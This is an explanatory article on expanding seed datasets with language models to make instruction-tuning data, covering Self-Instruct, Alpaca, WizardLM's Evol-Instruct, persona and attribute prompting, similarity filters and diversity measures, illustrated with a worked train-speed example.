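# Expanding seed datasets in breadth and depth with language models

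## What seed expansion is and why it is done

Seed expansion is a way of making training data for language models. It starts from a seed set, often a few hundred examples that people wrote or checked. A developer shows some of these to a language model, asks for new ones, adds the good ones to the collection and repeats the process. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) grew 175 examples into more than 52,000 instructions this way.

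Seed expansion usually produces an instruction dataset. Each entry has an instruction in ordinary language and an output that carries it out, and many also have an input to the instruction. The boundary between instruction and input is not strict. For example, "Write an essay about school safety" can be a complete instruction, or "school safety" can be the input to a general instruction to write an essay.

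Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large general collection. The trainer gives the model an instruction and any input, then adjusts it so that the output in the dataset becomes a more likely continuation. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3 mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Wang and colleagues tested it on 119 held-out tasks, where its answers scored 6.8 out of 100 for word overlap with reference answers. After fine-tuning on the expanded data, it scored 39.9, compared with 40.8 for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training used human annotations and private user data.

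People could write all of this data themselves, but that is slow and expensive. An annotator needs creativity to think of a new task and expertise to solve it, and Wang and colleagues note that most people drift towards tasks that are already popular in language-processing research. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, add that crowd workers have little motive to be original and tend to fall back on predictable shortcuts. Tasks written by people may also be too easy. *WizardLM* (2023) reports that human-written instructions are mostly of easy or moderate difficulty, and suggests that this is because few annotators are experts, hard questions take a lot of mental effort and annotators tire. The evidence on difficulty is weaker than the evidence on cost, because the difficulty figures come from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their ChatGPT conversations,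 so they show what people ask a chatbot. Paid experts asked to write hard questions might do better, but they would cost more.

### The terms, and one example to carry them

A seed might be the question "A train travels 60 km in 40 minutes. What is its speed?" The answer is 90 km/h, because 40 minutes is two thirds of an hour.

The generator is the language model that receives the prompt and produces new examples. In breadth expansion, the builder asks it for an example on another topic or task, such as "A shop takes 15% off an €80 coat. What does the coat cost now?" (€68). In depth expansion, the builder asks it to rewrite the seed to be harder or more specific, as in "A train travels 60 km in 40 minutes, waits 10 minutes at a station, then travels 40 km in 30 minutes. What is its average speed for the whole journey?" The train covers 100 km in 80 minutes, so the answer is 75 km/h. Averaging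 the speeds of the two moving stretches gives 85 km/h, which is wrong. Such errors are a constant risk in depth expansion, because the generator has to work out a new answer to the harder question.

The pool is the growing collection of seeds and accepted examples from which the builder draws the next prompts. A round is one pass of generating examples, filtering them and adding the accepted ones to the pool. In this example, the pool could hold three questions after one round, and the second round could start from the coat question or the train question.

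Filtering requires some way to tell whether a new example merely rewords an old one. Counting shared words catches some cases. For the rest, builders use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, which a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, used lists of 1,536 numbers. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

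cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' vector lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. Texts with almost the same meaning score near 1. Lingo and Chhajer give the example of two product ideas, "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which share no words but have nearly identical embeddings. They rejected any new idea that scored above 0.85 against a stored one. An example that scores above such a threshold is called a near-duplicate.

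The filter should remove "A train covers 60 km in 40 minutes. How fast is it going?" because it only paraphrases the seed. If the threshold is too strict, the filter could also discard the three-stage journey, which shares the train, 60 km and 40 minutes but tests something the seed does not.

### Origins and present practice

The method took shape within about five months. In December 2022, Wang and colleagues released Self-Instruct, which used GPT-3 to generate examples and then trained GPT-3 on them. Honovich and colleagues released Unnatural Instructions the same month. They started with 15 examples, which took about an hour of human work, then showed a model three at a time and asked for a fourth. This produced 68,478 examples, and automatic rephrasing of the instructions brought the total to 240,670. Both teams checked 200 of their examples by hand and found only slightly more than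 half fully correct (54% and 56.5%), so the datasets contain much less sound data than their sizes suggest. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reused the 175 Self-Instruct seeds with a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as generator. It produced 52,000 examples for under $500 and fine-tuned a small open model on them for under $100. In a blind comparison, judges preferred the small model's answers 90 times and those of text-davinci-003 89 times, though the judges were five of the paper's own authors. In April 2023, *WizardLM* introduced Evol-Instruct, which started with Alpaca's 52,000 examples and expanded them to 250,000 over four rounds of mostly depth rewriting.

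Seed expansion was routine by 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic training data as having moved from a niche technique to a core part of aligning models and training them to reason. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) distinguishes seed expansion from direct prompting, which gives the generator a topic and a format but no examples. It lists Self-Instruct, WizardLM and several newer systems under seed expansion. CodecLM turns each seed into a short description of its task type, domain and difficulty, and generates from the description. Autodata is an agent that creates, evaluates and revises data, while an outer loop improves the agent. The survey also includes SAO, in which the model invents its own prompts by playing different characters. This stretches the term, since no person writes a seed.

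The older recipes remain in use. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that came partly from "Synthetic Instruction Evolution", in which a strong model adds complex constraints to simple instructions. This is depth expansion much as it was done in 2023, but with heavier filtering afterwards. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) criticises the Evol-Instruct family and its successors for relying on rules of thumb, fixed taxonomies and hand-made generators. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) objects that most builders still generate and filter a whole dataset before training starts, with little feedback from the model that will learn from it. Both papers are promoting alternatives, but the second criticism fits Self-Instruct, Alpaca and WizardLM well, since all three fixed their data before training.

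### What "diversity" can mean

According to Yang and colleagues, the main drawback of generating data from prompts is that the dataset narrows if the prompts or seed topics vary too little. Papers usually call this a loss of diversity, a term that covers at least three properties. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction between these properties from a 2007 framework by Stirling.

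Variety is the number of categories present, so a community with 20 species has more variety than one with 10. Balance is how evenly the members are spread across those categories. Three species with 100 animals each are more balanced than three with 150, 100 and 50. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Five bird species and five insect species are more disparate than ten insect species.

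A set of a thousand arithmetic questions might cover ten topics with a hundred questions each. Another set could cover the same ten topics with 910 questions about trains and ten about each of the others, which gives it the same variety but much worse balance. A third set could be spread evenly across ten topics but have low disparity because all ten are forms of transport, such as trains, buses, bicycles and ferries.

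How varied a dataset is depends on what counts as a category. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, point out that a researcher can take categories from labels in the data, find them by clustering, or treat every item as its own category. If "motion problem" is one category, a question about a cyclist adds no variety to a set that already has one about a train. Coverage is the share of the intended range that a dataset contains, so measuring it also requires someone to write down that range first. A dataset can have many categories and still have low coverage if it lacks the ones its builder needed.

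Estève and colleagues examined 188 papers that quantified diversity and found roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names. Among the measures that fit Stirling's scheme, counts of categories and average distances were the most common, and measures of balance alone were almost absent. This gap matters for expanded datasets because someone could report the number of topics and the average distance between examples without showing that nine tenths of the questions are about trains.

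### Three failures with the same symptom

Suppose a finished dataset does have far too many train questions. There are several ways to arrive there, and the repairs differ.

The generator may have repeated itself from one call to the next. Unless the builder supplies a record of earlier output, the model can't see it and returns to its most probable ideas. Lingo and Chhajer tested this by asking GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for five exam questions, clearing the conversation and repeating the request 200 times. The first 30 batches were varied. By batch 50 the same question structures were coming back with superficial changes, and 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was only 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the subject makes a large difference. The measure also misses copies of questions that first appeared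 after batch 50, so total repetition could be higher. Practitioners had long used countermeasures such as changing the seeds between batches, but this test repeated the same bare prompt.

Or the builder may have rewritten the same item too many times. In depth expansion, each rewrite becomes the input to the next, and these chains can return to earlier versions. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tested this with short programs that steer an agent around a grid. A model changed a program, then changed its own output, and so on for 300 steps, with no selection of better results. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited. Most of the remaining variation was in details, such as LEFT in place of RIGHT. A conventional operator that replaces a random part of the program with random code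 showed no comparable convergence, so the model itself seems to be responsible. The equivalent for the seed would be a train that becomes a bus, then a ferry, then a train again, while the question still divides a distance by a time.

It is less clear how far this applies to instruction data. Three hundred steps is far more than the four rounds in *WizardLM*, and the prompts were for changing a program, whereas Evol-Instruct's depth prompts are for making a question harder. However, Gurkan and colleagues cite similar results outside code, including chains of paraphrases that ended up alternating between two versions of a text.

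In both cases the generator stays the same, and a builder can find the fault by inspecting the data. Model collapse, by contrast, happens through training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) defines it as a degenerative process over generations of models, each of which learns from data that earlier ones produced. Early collapse removes rare content. In late collapse the models converge on something that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variation. If the rare questions in the pool are about rowing against a current, the first model might produce few of them and the second might see none, leaving more of the pool to questions about trains. One expansion by a stronger outside model, followed by one fine-tuning, is a different situation, and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative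 Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes the same distinction. Alpaca was built this way and so avoids this risk. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 learned from its own output, but only for a single step of the loop.

The terminology is also confusing. Lingo and Chhajer call repetition between batches "cross-batch mode collapse" and distinguish it from model collapse. But in *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, one of which is sometimes called "mode collapse". Some of the definitions require error to grow without limit, some count any increase, and others concern only the loss of rare data. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a figure in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which one research group called collapse and another did not. They also argue that many of the most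 alarming results assume that developers delete all earlier data before training each new model, which they consider unrealistic, although they take the loss of rare content seriously.

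## Writing the seeds and expanding them in breadth

Breadth expansion begins with people writing tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote the 175 seed tasks for Self-Instruct with their labmates. Each seed has one instruction and one worked instance, which consists of an output and, if the task needs one, an input. Twenty-five of the seeds are classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few fixed labels, and the other 150 have open answers.

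To generate new instructions, the team drew eight from the pool and put them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:". The list ended at "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continued it until it stopped on its own, hit the length limit or reached task 16, so one call could yield up to seven new instructions. The eight examples were the only guidance in the prompt, which didn't describe what makes a good task.

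Six of the eight tasks in each prompt always came from the hand-written seeds, and two came from tasks that GPT-3 had generated earlier. Wang and colleagues included the two to promote diversity. The fixed split kept three quarters of the examples in every prompt human-written, however large the pool grew. By the end, the pool held more than 52,000 instructions, so eight drawn at random would have included a hand-written one in only about one prompt in 38, and GPT-3 would have been imitating its own output nearly all the time.

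The drawback is that the prompts reuse the same seeds many times. If each call yields seven accepted instructions, generating 52,000 takes about 7,500 calls, which would show each seed roughly 257 times, and more if some instructions are rejected. The two places left for generated instructions would total only about 15,000 across those calls, so most generated instructions would never serve as examples. Much of the dataset therefore stays close to the seeds. Wang and colleagues did not compare 6-to-2 with other ratios, so a builder can treat it as a sensible guess and change it.

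A new instruction still needs an input and an output, and the order in which the generator writes them affects the data. When GPT-3 wrote the input first on classification tasks, the examples skewed towards one label. For an instruction to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. The team kept the input-first order for other tasks, but for classification tasks they had GPT-3 list the possible labels and then write an input to fit each one. To choose the order, they first had GPT-3 judge whether each new instruction was a classification task, using as examples 12 seed instructions that were and 19 that were not. It labelled 11,584 instructions as classification tasks and the other 40,861 as non-classification tasks.

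Wang and colleagues then dropped instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", because a text model usually can't carry them out. They also removed identical instances, instances with the same input but different outputs, and instances whose output only repeated the input. An instruction entered the pool only if its word overlap with every instruction already there was below 0.7. Accepted instructions could appear as examples in later prompts, and the loop continued until it had produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, at a cost of around $600.

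### What the word-overlap filter catches

The overlap score is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and scales it by the lengths of the texts. If the shared sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

The seed "A train travels 60 km in 40 minutes. What is its speed?" has 12 words, counting numbers as words and ignoring punctuation and capitals. The table compares it with four candidates.

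| Candidate | Words | Shared sequence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A train travels 90 km in 50 minutes. What is its speed? | 12 | 10 | 20/24 = 0.83 | rejected |
| How fast is a train covering 60 km in 40 minutes? | 11 | 7 | 14/23 = 0.61 | kept |
| The three-stage journey with a 10-minute wait | 30 | 12 | 24/42 = 0.57 | kept |
| A shop takes 15% off an €80 coat. What does the coat cost now? | 14 | 2 | 4/26 = 0.15 | kept |

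The filter handles the coat problem and the copy with new numbers correctly, but it misses "How fast is a train covering 60 km in 40 minutes?", a paraphrase of the seed with the same answer. A threshold of 0.6 would catch it and still keep the three-stage journey, but only narrowly, and a different wording would reverse the result. The journey problem contains all 12 words of the seed in order and passes only because it is long.

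Short instructions have the opposite problem. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the war" share five of their six words and score 0.83, the same as the two train questions, although a poetry dataset could use both. What counts as the instruction also affects the result. Wang and colleagues compared only the instructions, not the inputs, so if the instruction is "Work out the train's speed" and the numbers are in the input, a thousand sets of numbers count as one instruction with a thousand instances.

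Because ROUGE-L compares only words, the filter is mainly useful for stopping the generator from copying templates, and it takes little compute. Embeddings are needed to find examples that repeat the same meaning in different words.

### What the seeds have to do

Wang and colleagues use the seeds to encourage variety and to demonstrate correct ways of solving the tasks. Coding tasks in the prompt make new coding tasks more likely, and code in the example outputs helps the generator write code of its own. But a topic missing from the seeds gets into the dataset only if the generator happens to produce it, and careless answers in the examples make careless new ones more likely.

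Projects also reuse each other's seeds. Self-Instruct, Alpaca and WizardLM all build on the same 175 tasks from one university group. Unnatural Instructions began with only 15 seeds. Code Alpaca, a set of 20,000 coding instructions, grew from 21 seeds and a single prompt template. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Magicoder* that data made this way may inherit the biases of both the generator and the predefined tasks. These counts don't show how many seeds are enough, because the projects also used different generators and prompts.

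A plan for what the seeds should cover is more useful than a target number of seeds. *SearchInstruct* (Barati, Amiri and Faili, 2025) built training data about Iranian cooking and tourism, and gave the experts who wrote its seeds a guideline. The guideline covered the subcategories of the domain, the variety and realism wanted, and the types of question that a model can't easily derive from documents, such as those calling for abstract reasoning or subjective judgement. This is good advice for other domains too, since expert time is best spent on what the generator does badly.

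They also tried a mixed procedure in which annotators asked a strong model for a full list of subtopics, had it write several questions of set types for each, and then selected, edited or rewrote the results. This gave about twice as many seeds per annotator. But any subtopic the model overlooks will probably be missing from the seeds too, unless the annotators write their own list before they look at the model's.

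The seeds for a school maths dataset should differ in more than their stories. Besides word problems about speed and discounts, the set might include a question laid out as a table, one that asks the pupil to find the mistake in a worked answer, and one that can't be solved because a number is missing. The generator can easily supply more stories, but it probably won't produce an unsolvable question.

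Seeds should also not overlap with the test data. Leakage through a seed is worse than leakage through an ordinary training example because each seed, by the count above, helps to prompt about 1,800 new instructions. Wang and colleagues wrote their seeds without consulting the benchmark and then checked the overlap. The average ROUGE-L score between a seed and its closest test instruction was 0.21 for the research benchmark and 0.34 for their own 252 user-style instructions. One seed was identical to a test instruction, "answer the following question", but the questions that followed were different.

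### Asking for something rarer

Self-Instruct gets breadth by mixing unrelated tasks in one prompt. The in-breadth prompt of Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM*, tells the generator to take inspiration from a single instruction and write a "brand new" one in the "same domain" that is "even more rare". The new instruction should be about as long and difficult as the original, and people must be able to understand and answer it.

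For the train question, a good result might be "A glacier slides 30 m in 120 days. How far does it move in a day?" (25 cm). It is about as hard as the seed, but its subject is far less common.

The words "same domain" in the prompt keep the generator from drifting to the subjects it writes about most readily, and they roughly preserve the mix of subjects in the seed set. They also make it unlikely that a subject with no seed example will ever get one. Starting from the train question, the generator can get to the glacier example, and perhaps to the coat example if it takes the domain to be arithmetic, but not to a request to translate a letter. The prompt doesn't define how wide a domain is, so how far each step can go depends on how the generator interprets the word.

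The word "rare" is just as loose. The generator gets one instruction and not the pool, so it cannot take into account what is already common there. Two hundred train questions could each lead to a question about the glacier, and WizardLM's filters would keep them all because they don't compare a new instruction with the rest of the pool. The filters remove a new instruction if it adds nothing to its parent, if the response is a short apology or contains only punctuation and stop words, or if the instruction copies phrases from the rewriting prompt.

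Breadth was also a small part of WizardLM's method. In each of the four rounds, every instruction received one of six prompts at random, and only one of the six was for breadth. An instruction had a 48% chance, (5/6)⁴, of going through all four rounds without a breadth step. WizardLM could use so little breadth because it started from 52,000 instructions. A builder who started from 175 seeds and used the same settings would add very little variety.

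### Feeding in documents and code

In both methods, anything that isn't in the seeds has to come from the generator. Wang and colleagues warned that a model trained on such data might do well on tasks that are frequent in pretraining text and be brittle on uncommon ones. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) object more strongly in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, arguing that the variety of seed-driven data comes mainly from the seeds, so a seed set of practical size can't support data creation on a very large scale. A list of topics could replace the seeds, but they think a complete list is feasible only in a narrow field such as mathematics. The alternative is to add outside material to each prompt.

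Documents can provide facts that the generator lacks. In *SearchInstruct*, a model expands the seeds into new questions, then rewrites each question as a search query. The query retrieves texts from the web, a document collection or a specialist database, a filter removes the irrelevant parts, and a model writes the answer from the rest. Only the question and answer go into the training data, so the trained model has to learn the facts. Barati and colleagues produced 8,932 items on cooking and 7,560 on tourism this way, in three cycles.

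The project adds documents only after the questions exist, so the documents don't widen the range of questions. It chose this order because models trained on its earlier data, which came from documents and Evol-Instruct, did poorly when a user asked for several examples of something or for a recommendation that fitted personal constraints. Documents rarely contain such requests, so people had to supply them as seeds. The item counts overstate the breadth somewhat, because the expansion step allows paraphrases of a single seed.

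Starting from existing text widens the range of questions. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, took passages from a model's pretraining text that had few counterparts in an existing instruction dataset, such as code and scientific literature. A strong model then turned each passage into a question that made sense without the passage, and answered it. The combined dataset covered a wider range of material than the original, but some of the passages' variety was lost when the model rewrote them.

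A similar approach works for code. In OSS-Instruct, the method from *Magicoder*, Wei and colleagues took 80,000 files of openly licensed code, half of them Python and the rest from eight other languages, and cut a random stretch of 1 to 15 consecutive lines from each. They showed each snippet to a strong model and asked it to invent a coding problem inspired by the snippet, with a solution. After cleaning, about 75,000 problems remained. The snippets need not be complete or interesting. A few import statements, including one for a library that simulates electric motors, led to a task about training an agent to control a motor. The opening lines of an unfinished Java class with "bank" in its name led to a banking application. The snippets give the model unexpected starting points. A model asked only for "a coding problem" seems unlikely to come up with the motor task.

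Wei and colleagues tested whether the real code alone would improve the same base model by training it on 75,000 pairs of comments and functions taken directly from the source files. The model's score stayed at 34.1% on a Python benchmark and fell from 29.6% to 24.1% on six other languages. Training on the OSS-Instruct problems raised the two scores to 55.5% and 37.8%. Real code therefore helped as inspiration for new problems but not as direct training data. Wei and colleagues attributed the poor results of direct training to noise in the pairs.

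Their evidence for variety is weaker. They measured how closely each generated problem resembled its nearest neighbour among the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard Python test. On average, OSS-Instruct data resembled the test least, and Code Alpaca's Self-Instruct data resembled it most. This eases the concern that test problems leaked into the data, but a dataset can differ from HumanEval and still be repetitive. The model also skewed the data toward Python. Half the snippets were Python, but about 57% of the finished problems contained Python code, because the model sometimes wrote Python when given a snippet in another language.

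The same method would suit the maths dataset. A problem could start from a line in a railway timetable, a supermarket receipt or a table of tide heights, so that it uses real numbers instead of the round ones the generator tends to produce.

### Personas and attributes

A persona is a short description of an imagined person, such as "a moving company driver". Ge and colleagues found that adding a persona to a request for a maths problem changes the problem a language model writes. With the driver persona, the model writes a question about fuel on a furniture delivery, and with a chemical kinetics researcher, it writes one about the decay of a compound. Ge and colleagues therefore set out to collect as many personas as possible and built Persona Hub, which contains 1,015,863,523.

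Most of the personas started from web pages. A model read a text and described who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it, so a clinical guideline on injections for children yields a paediatric nurse. This misses people who leave little trace online, so in a second step the model was asked who has a close relationship with each persona, and the question was repeated six times. The nurse leads to a chronically ill child, and a shelter worker leads to a beggar. Near-duplicates were then removed, first by shared words and then by embeddings, with a similarity threshold of 0.9 for both.

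GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million maths problems using 1.09 million of these personas and no example problems. Two experts checked 200 of the challenging problems and found seven invalid, for instance because the conditions conflicted, a validity rate of 96.5%. They did not check the solutions, which another model wrote.

To test whether different personas lead to different problems, Ge and colleagues took 100 pairs of personas at each of three cosine similarities (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and compared the problems generated from each pair. More similar personas tended to produce more similar problems, though two problems were usually less alike than the personas behind them. Even when the personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had similarities between 0.6 and 0.75. Problems were more similar when the prompt fixed the subject as finance and probability. Ge and colleagues concluded that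 the personas can ensure diversity "even at a billion scale".

That goes well beyond the evidence. A few hundred pairs can't show how often two distant personas lead to the same problem. Embeddings also reflect the story, so a driver's question and a chemist's question will look far apart even when both come down to dividing one number by another. There are signs of this in the report's examples. A linguist persona led to a standard exercise on overlapping sets, counting how many of 100 conversations contain at least one of two phrases. The linguist is called Dr. Smith, as is the chemist in another example. Personas with mathematical expertise do better. A professor of group theory led to proofs about subgroups, so a dataset builder who wants varied mathematics should choose personas for their mathematical expertise.

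Persona collections have since grown in size and detail. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records with 1,290 dimensions each, for simulating people in surveys and software tests. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) compares million-scale collections, including PersonaGen-1M, which stores about five search queries with each persona. These queries are closer to a usable request than a job title is. According to *DeepPersona* (2025), synthetic personas often remain shallow. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from real social media posts to reduce contradictions and demographic bias. For breadth expansion, a persona's level of detail probably matters less than whether it changes the task as well as the setting.

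Specifying attributes in the prompt is a more direct way to control the output. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduces AttrPrompt, a method for generating labelled texts to train topic classifiers. The usual prompt names only the topic, for example by asking for a New York Times story about the federal budget. AttrPrompt also specifies a subtopic, length, style and location, chosen at random for each request. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their values, and people picked the good ones. For news, there were six locations, five styles, two lengths and ten subtopics per topic, which makes 600 combinations for each topic. The researchers also removed subtopics that could equally belong to a similar topic, since those would make the labels ambiguous.

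With the plain prompt, a classifier assigned 68.01% of the generated news to North America and 0.69% to Africa. The location attribute makes ChatGPT write about regions it would otherwise rarely cover. It adds no knowledge, since ChatGPT can already write about Africa. Classifiers trained on AttrPrompt data scored 6 to 10 points higher than those trained on plain-prompt data, and matched them at 5% of the ChatGPT cost. The gain seems to come from variety itself. When Yu and colleagues combined the individually best value of every attribute into one fixed prompt, the result was clearly worse than with randomly chosen values.

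The real New York Times articles also leaned heavily towards North America, so spreading locations evenly is a choice about the dataset's purpose and doesn't make it more realistic. Random combinations of attributes can also be absurd. A request for a story on the Affordable Care Act, set in Oceania and focused on state governments, produced a report on how New Zealand's state governments were implementing the Act, although New Zealand has no state governments and the Act is American law. A builder who combines attributes for a maths dataset, such as topic, format and difficulty, should remove impossible combinations before generating data.

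Attributes also did little to widen the vocabulary. The real news articles used about 70,800 different words, the plain-prompt articles 20,600 and the AttrPrompt articles 21,400. The gain was larger for Reddit posts, from 19,900 to 25,400, but that was still half the vocabulary of the real posts.

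## Expanding in depth

Most current recipes for depth expansion are based on Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM*. Evol-Instruct has five depth prompts. Each instructs the generator to make an instruction "a bit harder to handle" for systems such as ChatGPT while keeping it reasonable for people to understand and answer, and a further line names the operation to use. The table applies each operation to the train question from earlier sections ("A train travels 60 km in 40 minutes. What is its speed?").

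| Operation | What the prompt asks for | Possible rewrite | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | One more constraint or requirement | A train travels 60 km in 40 minutes of running time, plus a 5-minute stop. What is its average speed for the whole journey? | 80 km/h |
| Deepen | A deeper or broader question | A train travels 60 km in 40 minutes. What is its speed, and how many minutes would it save by going 30 km/h faster? | 90 km/h, 10 minutes |
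| Make concrete | Specific concepts in place of general ones | A regional train leaves Ashby at 09:50 and reaches Corley, 60 km away, at 10:30. What is its average speed in km/h? | 90 km/h |
| Add reasoning steps | An explicit need for several steps | A train travels 60 km in 40 minutes and returns at two thirds of that speed. What is its average speed for the round trip? | 72 km/h |
| Complicate the input | Data in a set format, such as JSON or XML | A JSON log of several trains with times and distances. What was train B's average speed? | Depends on the log |

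With the stop, the train covers 60 km in 45 minutes, which gives 80 km/h. If the rewrite were worded "in 40 minutes, including a 5-minute stop", the average would still be 90 km/h, and the speed while moving would be about 103 km/h. A generator that writes one version and answers the other produces a wrong training example. The round trip is also easy to get wrong, because averaging the two speeds gives 75 km/h, while the correct answer is 72 km/h.

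*WizardLM* found that complicating the input required worked demonstrations in the prompt, while the other four operations needed only the instruction. All five demonstrations are requests for help with code, such as how to hide a web page's scrollbar without losing the ability to scroll. Given these examples, a generator could easily turn the train question into a request for a Python script that reads a timetable, so a builder of maths data should probably write new demonstrations.

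### The word limit and the discard rules

The first four prompts allow the generator to add only 10 to 20 words. *WizardLM* sets this limit so that difficulty rises gradually, and suggests that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalise worse. The stop adds 12 words to the train question and the timetable adds 10. Four rounds at the upper limit would lengthen the question from 12 words to 92.

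The word limit controls length, which affects difficulty only indirectly. A generator can add 15 words about the colour of the seats without changing the arithmetic. No later step counts the words, so the generator can exceed the limit.

After each rewrite, the same model writes a response, and the four discard rules from the previous section determine whether the rewrite is kept. One rule discards a rewrite that adds nothing to its parent. ChatGPT compares the two and answers "Equal" if they have the same constraints and requirements and the same depth and breadth of inquiry, and "Not Equal" otherwise. Another rule discards a rewrite if its response contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means that the model struggled to answer. The other two discard a rewrite if its response contains only punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), or if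 the rewrite copies phrases from the rewriting prompt.

When a rewrite fails, the parent goes back into the pool unchanged and gets another attempt in the next round.

Expanding Alpaca's 52,000 instructions to 250,000 over four rounds took 624,000 model calls. That is three per instruction in each round, presumably one to rewrite it, one to compare the two versions and one to answer. If the 250,000 include the original 52,000, as the team's description of the final merge suggests, then about 198,000 of the 208,000 attempted rewrites were kept, or 95%.

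The filter passes 95% of its input, so it catches little beyond visibly broken output. None of its four rules checks whether an answer is right, so the 5-minute-stop question with the answer 90 km/h would pass them all. The "Equal" check compares a rewrite only with its immediate parent, so a chain that goes from a train to a bus and back to the original train question could pass at each step. The filter therefore does not rule out the convergence that Gurkan and colleagues saw in repeated rewriting.

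It is also uncertain how much harder the rewrites are. In *WizardLM*, ChatGPT rated their difficulty from 1 to 10, and the ratings rose with every round, but ChatGPT had also written the rewrites. In *CodeEvo* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2025), five people with programming experience rated the difficulty of coding problems from 1 to 5. The Evol-Instruct versions scored higher than the seeds on average, but not consistently. Problems from *CodeEvo*'s own method scored highest, with a mean of about 3.5. That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters judged by intuition without solving anything, and their instructions mentioned that "a new framework" had produced some of the problems.

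### What the random choice of prompts does

In each round, Evol-Instruct rewrites each instruction with one of six prompts chosen at random, the five above and the breadth prompt. If every rewrite succeeds, (5/6)⁴ or 48% of the chains of rewrites that start from a seed take no breadth step in four rounds, 39% take exactly one, and 13% take two or more. If 5% of rewrites fail whichever prompt is used, the share with no successful breadth step rises to about 50%.

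About 25,000 of the 52,000 seeds therefore produce lineages that stay with the seed's question throughout. Each lineage contributes five versions of that question, the seed and four rewrites, or about 125,000 items in total. So nearly half of the 250,000 instructions come in groups of five that share a starting point and may share most of their content, which the total count doesn't show.

The same 48% applies to each of the other prompts, so nearly half of the lineages never receive the request for more reasoning steps, which is probably the most useful prompt for a maths dataset. Only 28% of lineages go through four different prompts.

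A builder who picked the breadth prompt one time in three would cut the share of lineages without a breadth step to (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. Another option is to apply the prompts in a fixed sequence, as Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* to keep prompt choice from distorting their comparisons. They also left out the breadth prompt for maths and code seeds. A fixed sequence gives every seed the same treatment, but it also makes every lineage change in the same way.

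### Letting a model revise the rewriting prompt

Human experts write Evol-Instruct's prompts, and a way to make one kind of task harder may make no sense for another. For example, a stricter limit on running time can make a coding problem harder but doesn't apply to a request for travel advice. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore had a model work out the rewriting prompt, a method they call Auto Evol-Instruct.

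The method starts from a general prompt with four steps. The generator lists ways to make the instruction harder, plans which of them to combine, writes the new version within the same limit of 10 to 20 added words, and then reviews it for unreasonable parts. A second model, the optimiser, improves this prompt on a sample of about 2,000 instructions. In each round, the generator rewrites a batch of ten instructions, and the optimiser reads the results, describes what went wrong and edits the prompt. For example, if the rewrites are no harder than the originals, it adds a line requiring more complexity. The optimiser does this five times in parallel, and the next round uses the version with the lowest failure rate on 50 held-out instructions.

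The failure rate is calculated by applying simple rules to the responses. A reply that begins with "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark suggests that the rewrite no longer contains a request. A reply that contains "please provide" suggests that the rewrite has lost information. In one case, the instruction to classify "dog, cat, ant" became a request to sort objects into seven categories by seven criteria, but the rewrite left out the three animals.

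Zeng and colleagues rewrote the same seeds once with each method and fine-tuned the same models on the results. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, HumanEval tests Python programming, and AlpacaEval uses a model to judge general instruction following.

| Fine-tuned model and test | Seeds only | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 56.9 | 63.2 | 70.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, GSM8K | 70.6 | 79.2 | 82.5 |
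| CodeLlama-13B-Python, HumanEval | 57.9 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, HumanEval | 72.0 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 84.1 | 86.7 | 84.4 |

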